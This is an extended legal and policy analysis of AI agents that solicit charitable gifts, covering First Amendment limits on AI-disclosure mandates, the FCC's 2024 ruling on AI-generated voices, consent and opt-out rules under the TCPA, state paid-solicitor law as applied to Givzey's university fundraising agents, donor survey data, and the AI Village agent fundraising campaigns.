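A state that required any AI agent asking for a charitable gift to begin with "I am an AI" would rely on the *Riley* footnote. Professional status and AI status are both short, accurate facts about who is asking, and neither is a comment on the charity or its costs. The state would have a better case than in 1988 in one respect. Scalia thought that donors already assume solicitors are paid, but many people would not assume that a friendly text signed "Ella", or a lifelike voice with a first name, came from software. Givzey already has its agents disclose that they are AI, which makes it harder to argue that the burden is intolerable.

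The charity could answer that the footnote was about money. Donors who learn that a caller is a professional fundraiser know that someone will keep part of the gift, but "I am an AI" gives them no information about where it goes. An agent might leave the charity with more money than a call centre would. The charity could also argue that the rule falls hardest on small organisations, which cannot afford human staff to make the same appeal without the announcement, and that the state repeats North Carolina's mistake if donors hang up on hearing it. Courts can now consult experiments on how people respond to AI disclosure instead of guessing how donors will react.

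A narrower rule would bar an agent from denying that it is an AI and require it to answer truthfully when asked. North Carolina and Illinois both made fundraisers reveal their percentage on request, and nobody challenged either requirement in these cases. Even on Scalia's view, a state could punish a deliberate false denial. But this rule would help only people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI, and people will be least likely to suspect the most convincing agents.

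A law requiring a short notice at the start of a conversation would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it covered only agents that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. A law requiring the same notice on every letter drafted with software, including letters that a fundraiser had checked and signed, would be much harder to defend.

A requirement to say "I am instructed to persuade you to give" is more doubtful. The statement may be true, but it sounds like a warning about the caller's motives. Federal rules already make hired callers state that they are calling to ask for a donation, but that disclosure is a neutral description of the call. Anyone who hears a request for money knows that the person asking hopes to get it, so the state would struggle to identify a misunderstanding that the statement corrects.

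The sentence would be more informative in a message that does not ask for anything. Givzey's system sometimes chooses to build a relationship with a donor before requesting a gift, and a chatty text about campus news may not look like fundraising. But a state's power over solicitation is a weaker justification for regulating a message that contains no request. The state would have to show that the friendly text is part of an appeal, or find another reason to interfere with a university's correspondence with its alumni.

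### The same disclosures in a sale

If the agent were selling a product, the *Zauderer* test would probably apply, and a requirement to say "I am an AI" would be fairly easy to defend. The statement is factual, short and about the seller's own conduct. New York's pricing notice is longer and arguably more alarming, and it survived a challenge in the trial court.

The seller's best argument is that the notice does not describe the terms of the sale. The kettle and its price are the same whether a person or a program answers the customer's questions. This argument works better for a kettle than for financial advice or a support contract, where access to a person may be part of what the customer thinks they are buying. The seller could also cite *NIFLA* and demand evidence that shoppers suffer real harm when they mistake a program for a person.

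Requiring an agent to say "I am instructed to persuade you to buy" would often be pointless, because shoppers expect sellers to want a sale. The requirement makes more sense for an agent that looks like a neutral adviser, such as a shopping assistant that compares brands but has instructions to favour one. Its customers have a false impression, much like the clients in *Zauderer* who might have thought they would owe nothing if they lost. A more specific statement, such as "I recommend only this company's products", would correct that impression better and be easier to defend in court.

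### Whose speech it is

These arguments depend on an AI agent's messages being somebody's protected speech. The Court in *Riley* recognised both the charity and the fundraiser as speakers behind a hired caller's words, because the fundraiser has an independent interest in the speech even though it is paid. For Ella, the equivalent speakers would be the university and the software vendor. If a staff member reads and approves a message before it goes out, the university can plainly claim it as its own speech.

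The claim is weaker if the agent composes its own replies. The Court presumed in *Riley* that speakers know better than the government "what they want to say and how to say it". Nobody at the university decided what Ella would say about the ward, so a state could argue there was no such choice to protect. Courts have not settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

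Still, a human caller's improvised appeal is protected even though the charity doesn't choose every word of it either. The university also picked the cause, the source material and the goal. A disclosure law would require the university or its vendor to add to that appeal a sentence chosen by the state, whoever wrote the rest. A court would therefore probably treat the law as a burden on the operator's speech.

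Operators may not always want to win this point. If a university had claimed Ella's messages as its own speech, it could hardly argue that the software alone was responsible when the nurse complained about the ward. It could still rely on *Madigan* to argue that it did not know the promise was false, but that would be much less believable if other donors had already complained about the same promise and the university had left the agent running.

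## The FCC's ruling on AI voices and consent to be called

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires many callers to get permission before they dial, whereas a disclosure can only help someone who has already answered the phone. The Act covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice", while the FTC's telemarketing rule restricts only prerecorded messages. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act.

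### The ban and the 2024 ruling

The Act bans calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice to mobile phones, except in emergencies or with the person's prior consent. A similar ban covers home landlines, but there the FCC may exempt calls "not made for a commercial purpose". The Act separately bans calling mobiles without consent from an autodialer, equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it dials.

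The ban applies to calls that use an artificial voice, even if they don't use an autodialer. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) suggests otherwise in a passage on scams that use cloned voices, but this seems to be a mistake, since the Act joins the two conditions with "or". This matters for fundraising because an AI agent that calls people on a donor list is probably not using an autodialer.

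The ruling followed a political scandal in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary. The FCC's chairwoman proposed the ruling on January 31, with support from the attorneys general of 25 states and the District of Columbia, and the commission released it on February 8. According to a summary by the communications lawyer Dori, the Act's restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". They apply even if a live agent on the call controls the voice, which matches the FCC's earlier position on soundboard.

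An impersonation prompted the ruling, but its wording also covers synthetic voices that imitate nobody. If Ella phoned the nurse in such a voice, the university would still need the nurse's consent. The Act covers only outgoing calls, however, so the university could let an AI agent answer calls from alumni.

Even with consent, a caller that uses an artificial voice must identify itself at the start of the call and give a contact number. In a sales call, it must also offer an automated way to opt out. The caller does not have to say that the voice is AI-generated.

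### What consent each caller needs

The FCC's requirements for a call in an AI voice depend on whether it is a sales or charity call and whether it goes to a mobile or a landline.

| Caller | To a mobile phone | To a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Business making a sales call | Prior written consent | Prior written consent |
| Charity asking for a donation | Prior consent, spoken or written | None for up to three calls in any 30 days; prior consent beyond that |
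| Paid solicitor asking on a charity's behalf | Same as the charity, but the FTC's rule also applies | Same as the charity, but the FTC's rule also applies |

The landline exemption covers calls "by or on behalf of" a tax-exempt nonprofit, so a charity keeps it when it hires someone to make the calls. The three-call limit exists because Congress told the FCC in 2019 to cap the number of calls its exemptions allow. Exempt calls must also include an automated way to opt out. The exemption is less useful than it once was because most American adults now live without a landline.

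A university that ran its own voice agent would not be covered by the FTC's rule, but it would still need alumni's consent to call their mobile phones.

The FCC has long held that people give that consent when they knowingly give out their number, at least for calls related to their reason for giving it. The nurse gave hers for a reunion. The university could argue that fundraising is related to reunions, and she could reply that by filling out a form about a dinner, she did not agree to have a synthetic voice ask her for money three years later.

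Sellers need written consent, but a single web form can collect consent to calls from many companies at once. The FCC tried to end this with a rule that required separate consent for each seller. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect, finding that the agency had exceeded its powers. Someone who asks one website for an insurance quote may therefore have consented to calls from the AI agents of companies they have never heard of.

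### Texts

The FCC treats a text message as a call, but a text has no voice, so the ban applies only if the sender used an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read the definition of an autodialer narrowly, so equipment that only texts numbers from a stored list usually falls outside it. Givzey's agents text people from a donor database, so they probably do not need consent under the Act, although they would need it to deliver the same message in a voice call to the same mobile phone.

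Mobile carriers vet organisations that send texts in bulk, but the Congressional Research Service describes this as industry practice, not a federal requirement.

A text can also carry a video, like the one the Illinois Institute of Technology's agent sent to its donors. *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (January 2026) concerned a video attached to a political text. According to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the federal appeals court held that the Act regulates how someone makes or initiates a call, and that a video the recipient has to start is different from a recorded voicemail. On that reasoning, a charity could text donors a video of a talking avatar without the consent it would need for the avatar to phone them.

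### Withdrawing consent

In 2015 the FCC said that people could withdraw consent in any reasonable manner. In 2024 it gave callers at most ten business days to comply and adopted a "revoke all" rule, under which a request to stop one kind of automated message would stop every kind from that caller. Banks and utilities objected that a customer who turned off payment reminders would also lose fraud alerts. FCC staff postponed this part of the rule twice. Kelley Drye's *Important "Robocall" Regulatory Updates* (2026) describes the second waiver, which came in January 2026 and would have lasted until January 31, 2027.

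The FCC instead replaced the rule in an order released on October 1, 2026, effective November 25. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) that replying "stop" to a marketing message ends all marketing from that caller. A caller may treat the same reply to an "informational" message as covering only that category of message.

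Charity appeals seem to count as informational calls. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the draft order, defines an informational robocall as one that contains no advertisement and is not telemarketing. The FCC's definition of telemarketing covers attempts to sell goods, services or property, not requests for gifts. The draft's examples are appointment reminders and power cuts, so the commission may not have had donations in mind. Even so, if the nurse told a voice agent to stop calling about the nursing school, the university could argue that she had not objected to calls about the library. A paid solicitor would find this harder to argue, because the FTC requires it to stop all calls to her on that charity's behalf.

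The order also lets callers designate an exclusive way for people to opt out. They can choose an automated voice or key-press option, a reply containing one of seven standard terms such as "stop" or "unsubscribe", or a website or telephone number. Callers who clearly disclose the method in the call or text can ignore requests made any other way. Sales calls and exempt calls keep their existing opt-out requirements.

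Trade groups had argued that staff must read freely worded opt-out requests by hand, and that some people deliberately avoid the standard words so that they can sue. Consumer advocates also supported a designated method, provided that it was easy and automated. The argument about staff time is reasonable for a system that plays recordings or sends form texts, but much weaker for an AI agent, because software that can discuss a training ward with a donor can also recognize "please leave me alone" as an opt-out request. Under the new order, the agent's operator could still disregard that request if the agent had announced that people must opt out through a website.

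The FCC is still taking comments on whether to shorten the deadline from ten business days to seven and whether to make callers offer a single way to stop all their calls.

### The proposal to make callers disclose AI

In August 2024, six months after the ruling, the FCC proposed requiring callers to tell people when they use AI. The notice in the Federal Register broadly defined an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call or text that uses machine learning or similar technology to produce what the person hears or reads. It listed large language models and "predictive algorithms" as examples of such technology.

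Callers would have had to make the disclosure at two points:

- **When asking for consent.** A form that sought permission for artificial-voice calls would have to say that these might include AI-generated calls. A form for autodialed texts would need a similar statement about AI-generated content.
- **During the call.** A caller using an AI-generated voice would have to say so clearly at the beginning of each call.

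The first disclosure would let people refuse AI calls before receiving any. But callers already hold consent forms from many millions of people, and the FCC asked whether to exempt those forms, temporarily or permanently. If it did, most existing customers and donors would learn about the AI only when it called. The commission also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls but still receive other automated ones, and whether a special tone or an on-screen icon might work better than a spoken sentence.

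The proposal included an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls. Without it, the 2024 ruling might require them to get consent before calling a friend.

The proposal left a large gap by requiring disclosure in texts only if they were autodialed. An agent that texts people from a donor list would not have had to identify itself. The proposal also required only identity disclosure, so a caller could comply by saying "this call uses AI-generated technology" without explaining that its operator had set it up to secure a monthly gift.

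More than two years later, the FCC has not adopted the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 review lists no AI disclosure requirement among the duties in force. It describes a pending bill, the QUIET Act, that would require disclosure for robocalls that use AI to imitate a human. At the time, no committee in that Congress had held a hearing specifically on robocalls.

Since then the commission has mostly tried to cut its rules on calls. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* summarises proposals from October 2025, which included ending the FCC's limit on abandoned sales calls and relaxing what callers must disclose about their phone number in artificial-voice calls. None of the proposals in that summary would require an AI caller to identify itself. An earlier draft would also have repealed the duty to stop calling on request and the automated opt-out for prerecorded calls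 to mobiles. The commission dropped those two proposals after consumer groups objected, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

In September 2026 the FCC sought comments on a petition by the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, to let political groups call mobile phones with artificial voices without consent. The group argued that the current rules restrict free speech and that AI voices could help campaigns reach voters in more languages, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warned of more unwanted calls and of fakes that mimic recognisable voices.

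If political groups won such a waiver, charities would have reason to ask for one too, since both kinds of speech have strong constitutional protection. A lawsuit might not help them. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not exempt calls about government debts from the Act while banning calls on other subjects, but it struck down the exemption and left the ban in place for everyone.

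### What the FCC's rulings are worth in court

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a chiropractic practice sued McKesson, a healthcare company, for faxing it unsolicited advertisements in violation of the Act. During the case, the FCC ruled that the Act does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court believed it had to follow this ruling, because a federal statute gives appeals courts the exclusive power to set aside FCC orders and gives challengers only 60 days to petition them.

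The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a trial court hearing an ordinary lawsuit must interpret the Act for itself, with appropriate respect for the agency's view but without being bound by it. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court had ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An operator sued over an AI call can therefore argue that the 2024 ruling was wrong, even though the deadline for challenging it directly has passed.

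Trial courts have already used this freedom. In March 2026 a federal court in Maryland held that the Act does not require written consent even for prerecorded sales calls, because the Act says only "prior express consent". Sidley's *Maryland District Court Relies on Loper Bright to Hold Written Consent* (2026) describes a growing list of similar decisions. In those courts, spoken consent is enough for a business to use an AI voice, as it already is for charities under the FCC's regulations.

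Courts have also split over whether people can sue when a seller texts a number on the national do-not-call registry. A court in Georgia ruled in February that they cannot, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, because a text is not a "telephone call" under that part of the Act. A court in Illinois ruled that they can, as Orrick (2026) reported, and so did one in New Jersey. *"A Text Is a Call"?* (Backman and Taub, 2026) explains that the New Jersey court looked at what "telephone call" meant in 1991 and concluded that it was not limited to voice. The split matters little to charities because they do not have to check the registry.

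Courts have said very little about AI voices. The closest recent decision, *Mayhew v. Home Care Pulse* (June 2026), concerned voicemails that did not involve AI. TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026) reports that a Kansas judge let the lawsuit proceed because the messages were generic and nearly identical, which made it plausible that the caller had used a recording. An AI agent that words each voicemail differently would not leave that evidence. Recipients might strongly suspect a machine but struggle to show why, which is a practical reason to require disclosure at the start of a call.

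The FCC's ruling on AI voices should hold up better than its rule on written consent. The statute's ban includes the word "artificial", which naturally describes computer-synthesised speech, whereas the word "written" does not appear in its consent requirement. Speech synthesisers existed in 1991, so a court would not have to extend the meaning of "artificial" to cover a new invention.

An operator's best counterargument is probably that Congress was worried about machines that can't respond to the person they call. The landline ban refers to an artificial or prerecorded voice used "to deliver a message", which describes a recording better than a conversation. But the ban for mobiles, where most of the calls now go, does not contain that phrase. Being able to answer questions also doesn't seem to make a synthetic voice less artificial.

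### The cost of 10,000 calls

The Act lets a person who receives an unlawful call sue for $500, or for actual losses if those are higher. A court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. ComplianceHub.Wiki gives the same range for each message. Suppose that an AI agent makes 10,000 calls to mobiles without consent:

- At the basic rate, 10,000 × $500 = $5 million.
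- At the highest rate, 10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million.

ACS's calls raised less than ten cents each on average, so 10,000 calls at that rate would raise less than $1,000. An agent that raised a hundred times as much per call would bring in less than $100,000, and its operator would face a liability of at least 50 times what the agent raised.

A more typical operator would have consent for some of its calls. For example, a university's agent might phone 10,000 alumni once each. Of those calls, 1,000 go to landlines and fall within the exemption, and 7,000 go to mobiles for which the university has good records of consent. The other 2,000 go to mobile numbers that came from a data broker. The university could be liable for $1 million to $3 million for those 2,000 calls, and a second round to the same people would double that. An AI agent could easily make the second round before anyone has checked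 where the numbers came from.

The university could owe these amounts but would probably pay less. Few people would sue over a single $500 claim, so the total becomes a serious threat only if a court lets one person represent everyone the agent called. Courts sometimes refuse to allow this. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* also covers a case in which a court in Pennsylvania refused because the plaintiffs had no adequate way to identify the members of the group. An operator of AI agents might find this defence harder to use, since its software would normally log every number it called and every word it spoke.

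Government penalties are a weaker threat. The FCC can impose fines but cannot sue to collect them, so it must refer unpaid ones to the Department of Justice. Between January 2018 and November 2023 it referred nine robocall cases, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the department actively pursued two. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

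## Universities' AI fundraisers and the law on paid solicitors

State charity law covers requests for donations in any medium, including texts and emails, which the FCC's consent rules mostly don't cover. Legislators didn't write it with software in mind, and it is unclear whether the duties it places on paid solicitors apply to Givzey, whose AI agents have raised money for about 200 institutions.

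### What the agents decide and what staff check

Givzey calls its agents Virtual Engagement Officers, and each client names its own, such as Wren at William & Mary or Scarlet at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Besides texts and emails, the agents send videos of a talking avatar and notes in robotic handwriting. A human fundraiser at Baylor University handles 100 to 200 people at a time, while the agents Faith and Sophia handle 1,200, according to Henderson's *Say ‘hello’ to Faith and Sophia* (2026).

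In *Autonomous fundraising*, the company's founder, Adam Martel, compares the design to a self-driving car. The software takes in a donor's giving history, the institution's current campaigns, and outside factors such as the time of year or the economy. It then picks a channel and a kind of message, and adjusts to the donor's reply. In a 2025 interview with Enrollify, Martel said the system uses only 12 to 15 pieces of data about each donor.

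When William & Mary gained the top classification for American research universities, Wren began telling the people in its portfolio. Some wrote back to ask what the status meant and how the university would keep it. A staff member who helps supervise Wren told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Wren answered them almost instantly with details of current projects.

Staff guide the agents in advance and check on them afterwards. They supply the source material and can tell an agent to promote an event or mention a biology trip to donors interested in the subject. Scarlet emails its supervisor, Susan Lewers, a weekly summary of whom it contacted and what it plans next. Lewers added her email address and phone number to its portfolio so that she receives what donors receive, and she tests it with questions from her personal account.

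None of this would have stopped the year-end video that Scarlet texted to its whole portfolio before Lewers had seen it. Lewers lets the agent act freely because it can use only approved material, and the video contained nothing else. But approving the material doesn't determine how the agent will combine it or who will receive the result. In the 2024 pilot, the most common errors involved names, such as writing to only one spouse when the couple had asked the university to write to both.

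### From opting in to opting out

When Givzey announced the product in June 2024, it promised that the agent would begin every relationship by identifying itself as a virtual fundraiser for a particular organisation, and would then ask for "opt-in permission to communicate with AI" (*Version2 Launches with AI Lab*, 2024). The agent itself would send the first message, so this permission fell short of consent to contact.

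The company seems to have kept the promise about identity. Martel told Enrollify that the agents always identify themselves as AI in their outreach, Vezner reports that Illinois Tech tells donors Scarlet is not a real person, and William & Mary's *Advancement Staff* page calls Wren "our AI virtual engagement officer". However, these accounts come from the company and its clients. A donor who skimmed the first message also might not realise months later that a birthday greeting from Wren came from software.

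Universities have mostly stopped promising to ask permission before their AI fundraisers contact people. In 2024, William & Mary's *W&M Launches Groundbreaking Pilot Program in Autonomous Fundraising* stated that "only those who opt-in" would work with the agent. The following year, two Ohio universities still invited people to sign up on a website, according to Gorny's *UToledo Foundation Embraces Innovation with AI Engagement Officer* (2025) and Hometown Stations' *University of Findlay launches AI-Powered engagement tool for alumni* (2025). But Baylor now offers an opt-out, and Russell Sage College's *Russell Sage Launches Virtual Engagement Officer to Initiate Increased Connection* announced simply that the agent would contact a pool of 1,000 alumni.

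Wheaton College in Massachusetts also lets people opt out or ask for a human. The Wheaton Wire's *Human & Chatbot* reports that the college made no general announcement about the agent, and that one student heard about it from another who had seen the vendor's post on LinkedIn.

Universities have a reason to prefer opt-outs, because requiring donors to opt in could leave the agent with few people to write to. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that when William & Mary tried the agent on 45 donors in the summer of 2024, about 9% responded or gave. If the same share of a 1,000-donor portfolio opted in, the agent could write to only 90 people.

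### Who does the asking

California's definition of a commercial fundraiser, as Adler & Colvin summarise it, covers any legal entity that does at least one of these things for pay:

- asks for charitable gifts
- receives or controls the money that people give in response
- hires paid people to do either
- plans or advises on appeals in return for a percentage of the gifts.

Fundraising counsel may do none of them. Givzey can therefore be counsel only if somebody else is doing the asking.

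The company could argue that the university does the asking and the agent is only its tool. The university chooses the portfolio, supplies the material, lets the agent use its name and supervises the results. A company that rents out bulk-email software doesn't become a paid solicitor when a charity uses the software to send an appeal. GoFundMe's *Terms of Service* (2025) take this position for a fundraising website, stating that "We do not solicit donations" and that the company has no role that would require it to register as a fundraiser or counsel. William & Mary Foundation's *Donor Privacy & Protection Policy* (2026) similarly calls the companies behind its communications systems "service providers and technology partners".

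The comparison with bulk email is weak, though, because a charity using bulk email software writes the appeal and decides who gets it, while Givzey's agent writes the appeal itself and decides when each donor should receive one. The company's publicity also makes the argument harder. Martel writes that the agent has "successfully solicited and closed gifts", and The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions* reports that the agents "cultivate, steward, and solicit donors" and complete these activities themselves. A regulator would certainly quote this marketing language, although it doesn't decide the legal question.

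California exempts a charity's own employees from both categories. Some universities present the agent as a colleague, as Illinois Tech does by listing Scarlet on its "Meet the Team" page, but software is not an employee, and the company that runs it is a contractor. Because the agent is software, Givzey also has not hired a "compensated person" to solicit, so California would have to show that the company itself solicits through its software. That doesn't seem hard to show, since ACS made its appeals with recordings and the FTC treated the company as the one asking.

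California would probably win this argument if the agent sent requests that nobody at the university had read. It would have a weaker case if a staff member approved every request, because the university would then be making the request.

The answer also depends on what each client uses the agent for. The Cleveland Stater's *Meet Ava, CSU's AI-powered virtual engagement officer for alumni* describes an agent that sends birthday messages, event invitations and surveys. After hearing from it, 46 alumni gave a total of more than $7,500 "without us even asking for it", Cleveland State University's director of annual giving said. California's definition of solicitation involves a request, so an agent that only prepares people to give might not be soliciting. Illinois Tech similarly planned to have Scarlet prepare donors for major gifts before a human fundraiser took over.

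San José State University, in California, has a different plan. According to Spartans Athletics' *Meet Sami, an intelligent Virtual Engagement Officer* (2026), Sami will "recommend giving opportunities, and guide supporters through the donation process". An agent probably could not do that without asking for money.

North Dakota law avoids much of this difficulty. The statute, which CounselStack publishes, defines a "professional fundraiser" as a person whose paid service to a charity involves soliciting contributions. Urban Institute notes that the definition also includes fundraising counsel. Givzey would therefore be a professional fundraiser whether it asked for gifts or only advised on them, and would fall outside the definition only by showing that it did neither.

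### The fee and the money

Cleveland State's foundation agreed to pay about $75,000 for 18 months of its AI agent, or about $50,000 a year. In California, a fixed fee like this helps Givzey avoid being classed as a commercial fundraiser only if the company has already shown that it isn't the one asking for donations. A percentage fee would make it a commercial fundraiser even if university staff sent every appeal.

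A charity that pays a fixed fee bears the risk that gifts will fall short of it. ACS's clients kept very little of each gift, but the fee came out of the gifts and so could not exceed them. Cleveland State's early gifts came to a tenth of the contract price, though the contract was still running and fundraising was not yet the agent's main job. If an agent raises more than the fee, the charity keeps the difference.

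Givzey's own figures suggest that results vary widely:

| Period | Total raised, according to Givzey | Spread across | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to July 2025 | $2 million | 50 institutions | $40,000 per institution |
| About a year, as reported by The NonProfit Times | More than $4 million | About 150 agents | About $27,000 per agent |
| From the start to 2026 | More than $20 million | More than 250 deployments | About $80,000 per deployment |

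Pulse 2.0 also relays the company's claim that the average client earns about four times what it spends in a year. At Cleveland State's price, each agent would have to raise $200,000 a year. Bucknell University's agent raised more than $250,000, but this was far above the average, and Cleveland State believed it was paying less than other clients. The claim might be true if other clients actually pay much less, or if the company's figure excludes agents that have not yet worked a full year.

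The totals also include gifts that people might have made anyway. Enrollify credits Bucknell's agent with 21% of the donations on the university's Day of Giving, when many alumni would presumably have given without the agent.

California also considers who holds the money. If donors pay through the university's website, Givzey neither receives nor controls their gifts. If payments pass through an account that Givzey controls, Givzey is a commercial fundraiser even if the university wrote the whole appeal. The state exempts banks, as well as companies that open donors' mail and deposit the gifts in an account that only the charity controls.

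Oregon applies a similar test to advisers. According to Urban Institute's notes, counsel there must register if they advise on direct mail, have access to contributions or have authority to pay expenses. A vendor that never handled the money could still meet the first condition if it advised a university on which donors to send notes by mail.

A company that supplies only software may have no duties under these rules. But California's separate law on fundraising platforms suggests that the state interprets "only software" narrowly. Under the bill text in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, a platform's technical vendor loses its exemption if it "otherwise enables acts of solicitation" on its own platform.

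### What each category requires

Perlman & Perlman's *Charitable Solicitation Registration and/or Filing Requirements* (2025) shows that the distinction between a solicitor and counsel matters more in some states than in others. California, Illinois and Massachusetts require both to register. Alaska requires only solicitors to register, so a vendor that it classified as counsel would avoid the bond and the script filing.

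| State | If the vendor is a paid solicitor | If the vendor is fundraising counsel |
|---|---|---|
| California | Register, sign a written contract, notify the state of each campaign, and disclose its name and status when asking | Register, unless it earns $25,000 a year or less from such work; sign a written contract; notify the state in a similar way |
| Alaska (bond and filings as of 2019) | Register, post a bond, and file contracts and scripts | No registration |
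| North Dakota | Register as a professional fundraiser | Register as a professional fundraiser |

The bond would probably protect donors less with a software vendor than with a call centre. The state can claim against the bond if a fundraiser misuses donors' money, but a software vendor may never hold that money.

In California, whether Givzey is a commercial fundraiser mainly affects what donors learn when the agent asks for money. Givzey says the agent introduces itself as an AI and names the institution it represents. If the company is a commercial fundraiser, each request must also disclose the company's name and that status, a requirement the *Riley* footnote seems to allow. The nurse would then learn that a company is earning money from the conversation.

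Arkansas requires more. According to Labyrinth's *Professional Fundraiser Disclosures*, a solicitor there must disclose its professional status when asking for money and, if the donor inquires, the percentage of the funds that it receives and the percentage that the charity keeps. A vendor on a fixed fee has no set percentage, so it would have to divide its fee by the total raised so far, and the result would change with every donation. An AI agent could calculate this instantly, but in the first months of a contract it might have to tell donors that the fee exceeded everything raised.

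Other duties assume that a person is asking for the money. Perlman & Perlman's chart lists several states, including Illinois and Florida, that register individual solicitors as well as the firms they work for. One such statute, included in Urban Institute's *Does the state require specified disclosures to donors?*, requires each solicitor to sign an application and pay $25 before asking anyone for money. An AI agent can't sign an application, so the firm would probably register and nobody would register for the agent.

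California's advance notice must name a supervisor, who at a call centre would be one of the firm's managers. Lewers, who works for the university, directs Illinois Tech's agent. If she is the supervisor, the agent looks more like the university's own tool. If the supervisor is someone at Givzey, the state would want to know how many of the agent's outgoing messages that person sees.

Colorado's reporting rule would suit these agents better because it allows for campaigns with no end date. Urban Institute's *Does the state require annual financial reporting by commercial fundraisers?* quotes the rule, which applies to a "professional fundraising consultant". The consultant must report gross proceeds and itemised expenses to the charity within 90 days of the end of a campaign, or on each anniversary if the campaign lasts more than a year. An officer of the company must certify the report,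 and the state can ask for a copy. These certified figures would be more useful than the totals in Givzey's publicity.

Universities have their own reason to determine whether an AI fundraising vendor must register. A California charity may not hire a commercial fundraiser or fundraising counsel that has failed to register as required, and it may void the contract if it finds out later. A university that is itself exempt from registering would still have to check its vendor.

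### Few opt-outs and many worried donors

Givzey reports that only 0.1% of donors opt out, or about one person in a typical portfolio. Yet in Chappell and Koshy's September 2026 survey, 70.2% of donors were concerned about bots portrayed as humans. The next most common concern, automated decisions about grants, was 20 points lower.

Givzey's agents say that they are AI, so the objection most donors selected in the survey does not describe them. Far fewer selected AI support chatbots (36.1%) or AI-generated appeals and reports (32.0%). Someone could object strongly to a bot that pretends to be a person and still not mind hearing from Wren. Other results were worse for Givzey. In the same survey, 40.3% were uncomfortable with appeals that AI had personalised, and 32.3% said they would be less likely to give after a charity announced that it was using AI, compared with only 11.0% who said they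 would be more likely to.

The opt-out rate is a poor measure of what donors think, because ignoring a text is easier than opting out. In March 2025, Givzey reported more than 50,000 activities with donors and just over 3,000 engagements, so most of what the agents sent apparently drew no response. Donors who delete the messages, or stop giving the following year, don't count as opt-outs. The rate would be more informative if the universities also published the opt-out rate for their ordinary emails.

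Universities also chose people who had little reason to complain. William & Mary began with non-donors and people it expected to give very little, so that a mistake would do less damage. Annette Boorman, a Baylor donor who already has a human contact at the university, told Henderson that she would opt out if an agent wrote to her. No agent had, so the opt-out rate does not include her objection. Donors in the pilot's early portfolios may have been even less likely to object, because at first they had to opt in.

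Survey answers have the opposite weakness. They can overstate concern, because respondents give up nothing by ticking a box. Chappell and Koshy found that among donors who would give the same or more after an AI announcement, 55.6% still selected bots portrayed as humans as a concern. Question format also affects the answers a great deal. In 2025, 3% ticked "nothing would make me comfortable" on a checklist of safeguards. A year later, when respondents ranked the same options, 21.0% put it first.

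In the survey, 77.9% of donors aged 60 to 75 were concerned about bots portrayed as humans, compared with 61.7% of those under 30. Yet Martel, who had expected younger alumni to respond most, says that people aged 50 to 70 engage with the agents more than any other group. Many of them tell the agents that they haven't heard from their university in 15 or 20 years. Older alumni may object to deception but enjoy attention from their university, even when it comes from software.

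Some donors may also enjoy the messages because they have forgotten, or never noticed, that an AI sends them. Lambert, who runs fundraising at William & Mary, says many donors wish Wren happy holidays in return. People are polite even to software they know is software, so these replies don't show that anyone has been fooled, but an opt-out rate can't rule that out either.

Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to have made donors more accepting of it. The share of donors who called themselves very familiar with AI rose from 31.6% in 2024 to 49.7% in 2026, while the share who would give less after an announcement barely changed, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Each year's survey used a different sample, so the results can't show whether individual donors' opinions changed.

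Givzey counters that about 43% of the donors its agents engaged gave more than in the previous year, according to Pulse 2.0. But people who reply to a fundraiser are more likely to be generous already, and some donors increase their gifts every year unprompted. A university could learn more by choosing at random which donors the agent contacts, then comparing what contacted and uncontacted donors give over the next few years. Cleveland State has more than 140,000 alumni in its database and an agent that can write to only a fraction of them, so it could easily form a comparison group.

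## The AI Village campaigns and agents that no charity hired

When a university hires Givzey, a regulator can start with the contract, but AI agents have also raised money for charities that never hired anyone. In April 2025 Sage, an American nonprofit that runs the website AI Digest, gave four AI agents a computer each, a shared chat room and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. The agents chose the charity themselves and raised $1,984. The project, called AI Village, streams the agents' work online. It repeated the exercise in 2026 with stronger models, which raised $510.

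### The 2025 campaign

At first, the team consisted of two of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, working about two hours a day. According to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a model-written summary that may contain errors, the agents chose Helen Keller International after briefly discussing figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. One agent cited a cost of "$3,500 per life saved" through vitamin A supplements. The agents later added Malaria Consortium for donors in the European Union. Helen Keller International received $1,481 and Malaria Consortium $503.

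Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the asking. AI Village's *Season 1 Recap* credits it with setting up a JustGiving donation page, tweeting regularly, hosting a public Q&A, sending a press release, and posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who try to give as cost-effectively as possible. Its most successful tweets were a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about donations for malaria prevention.

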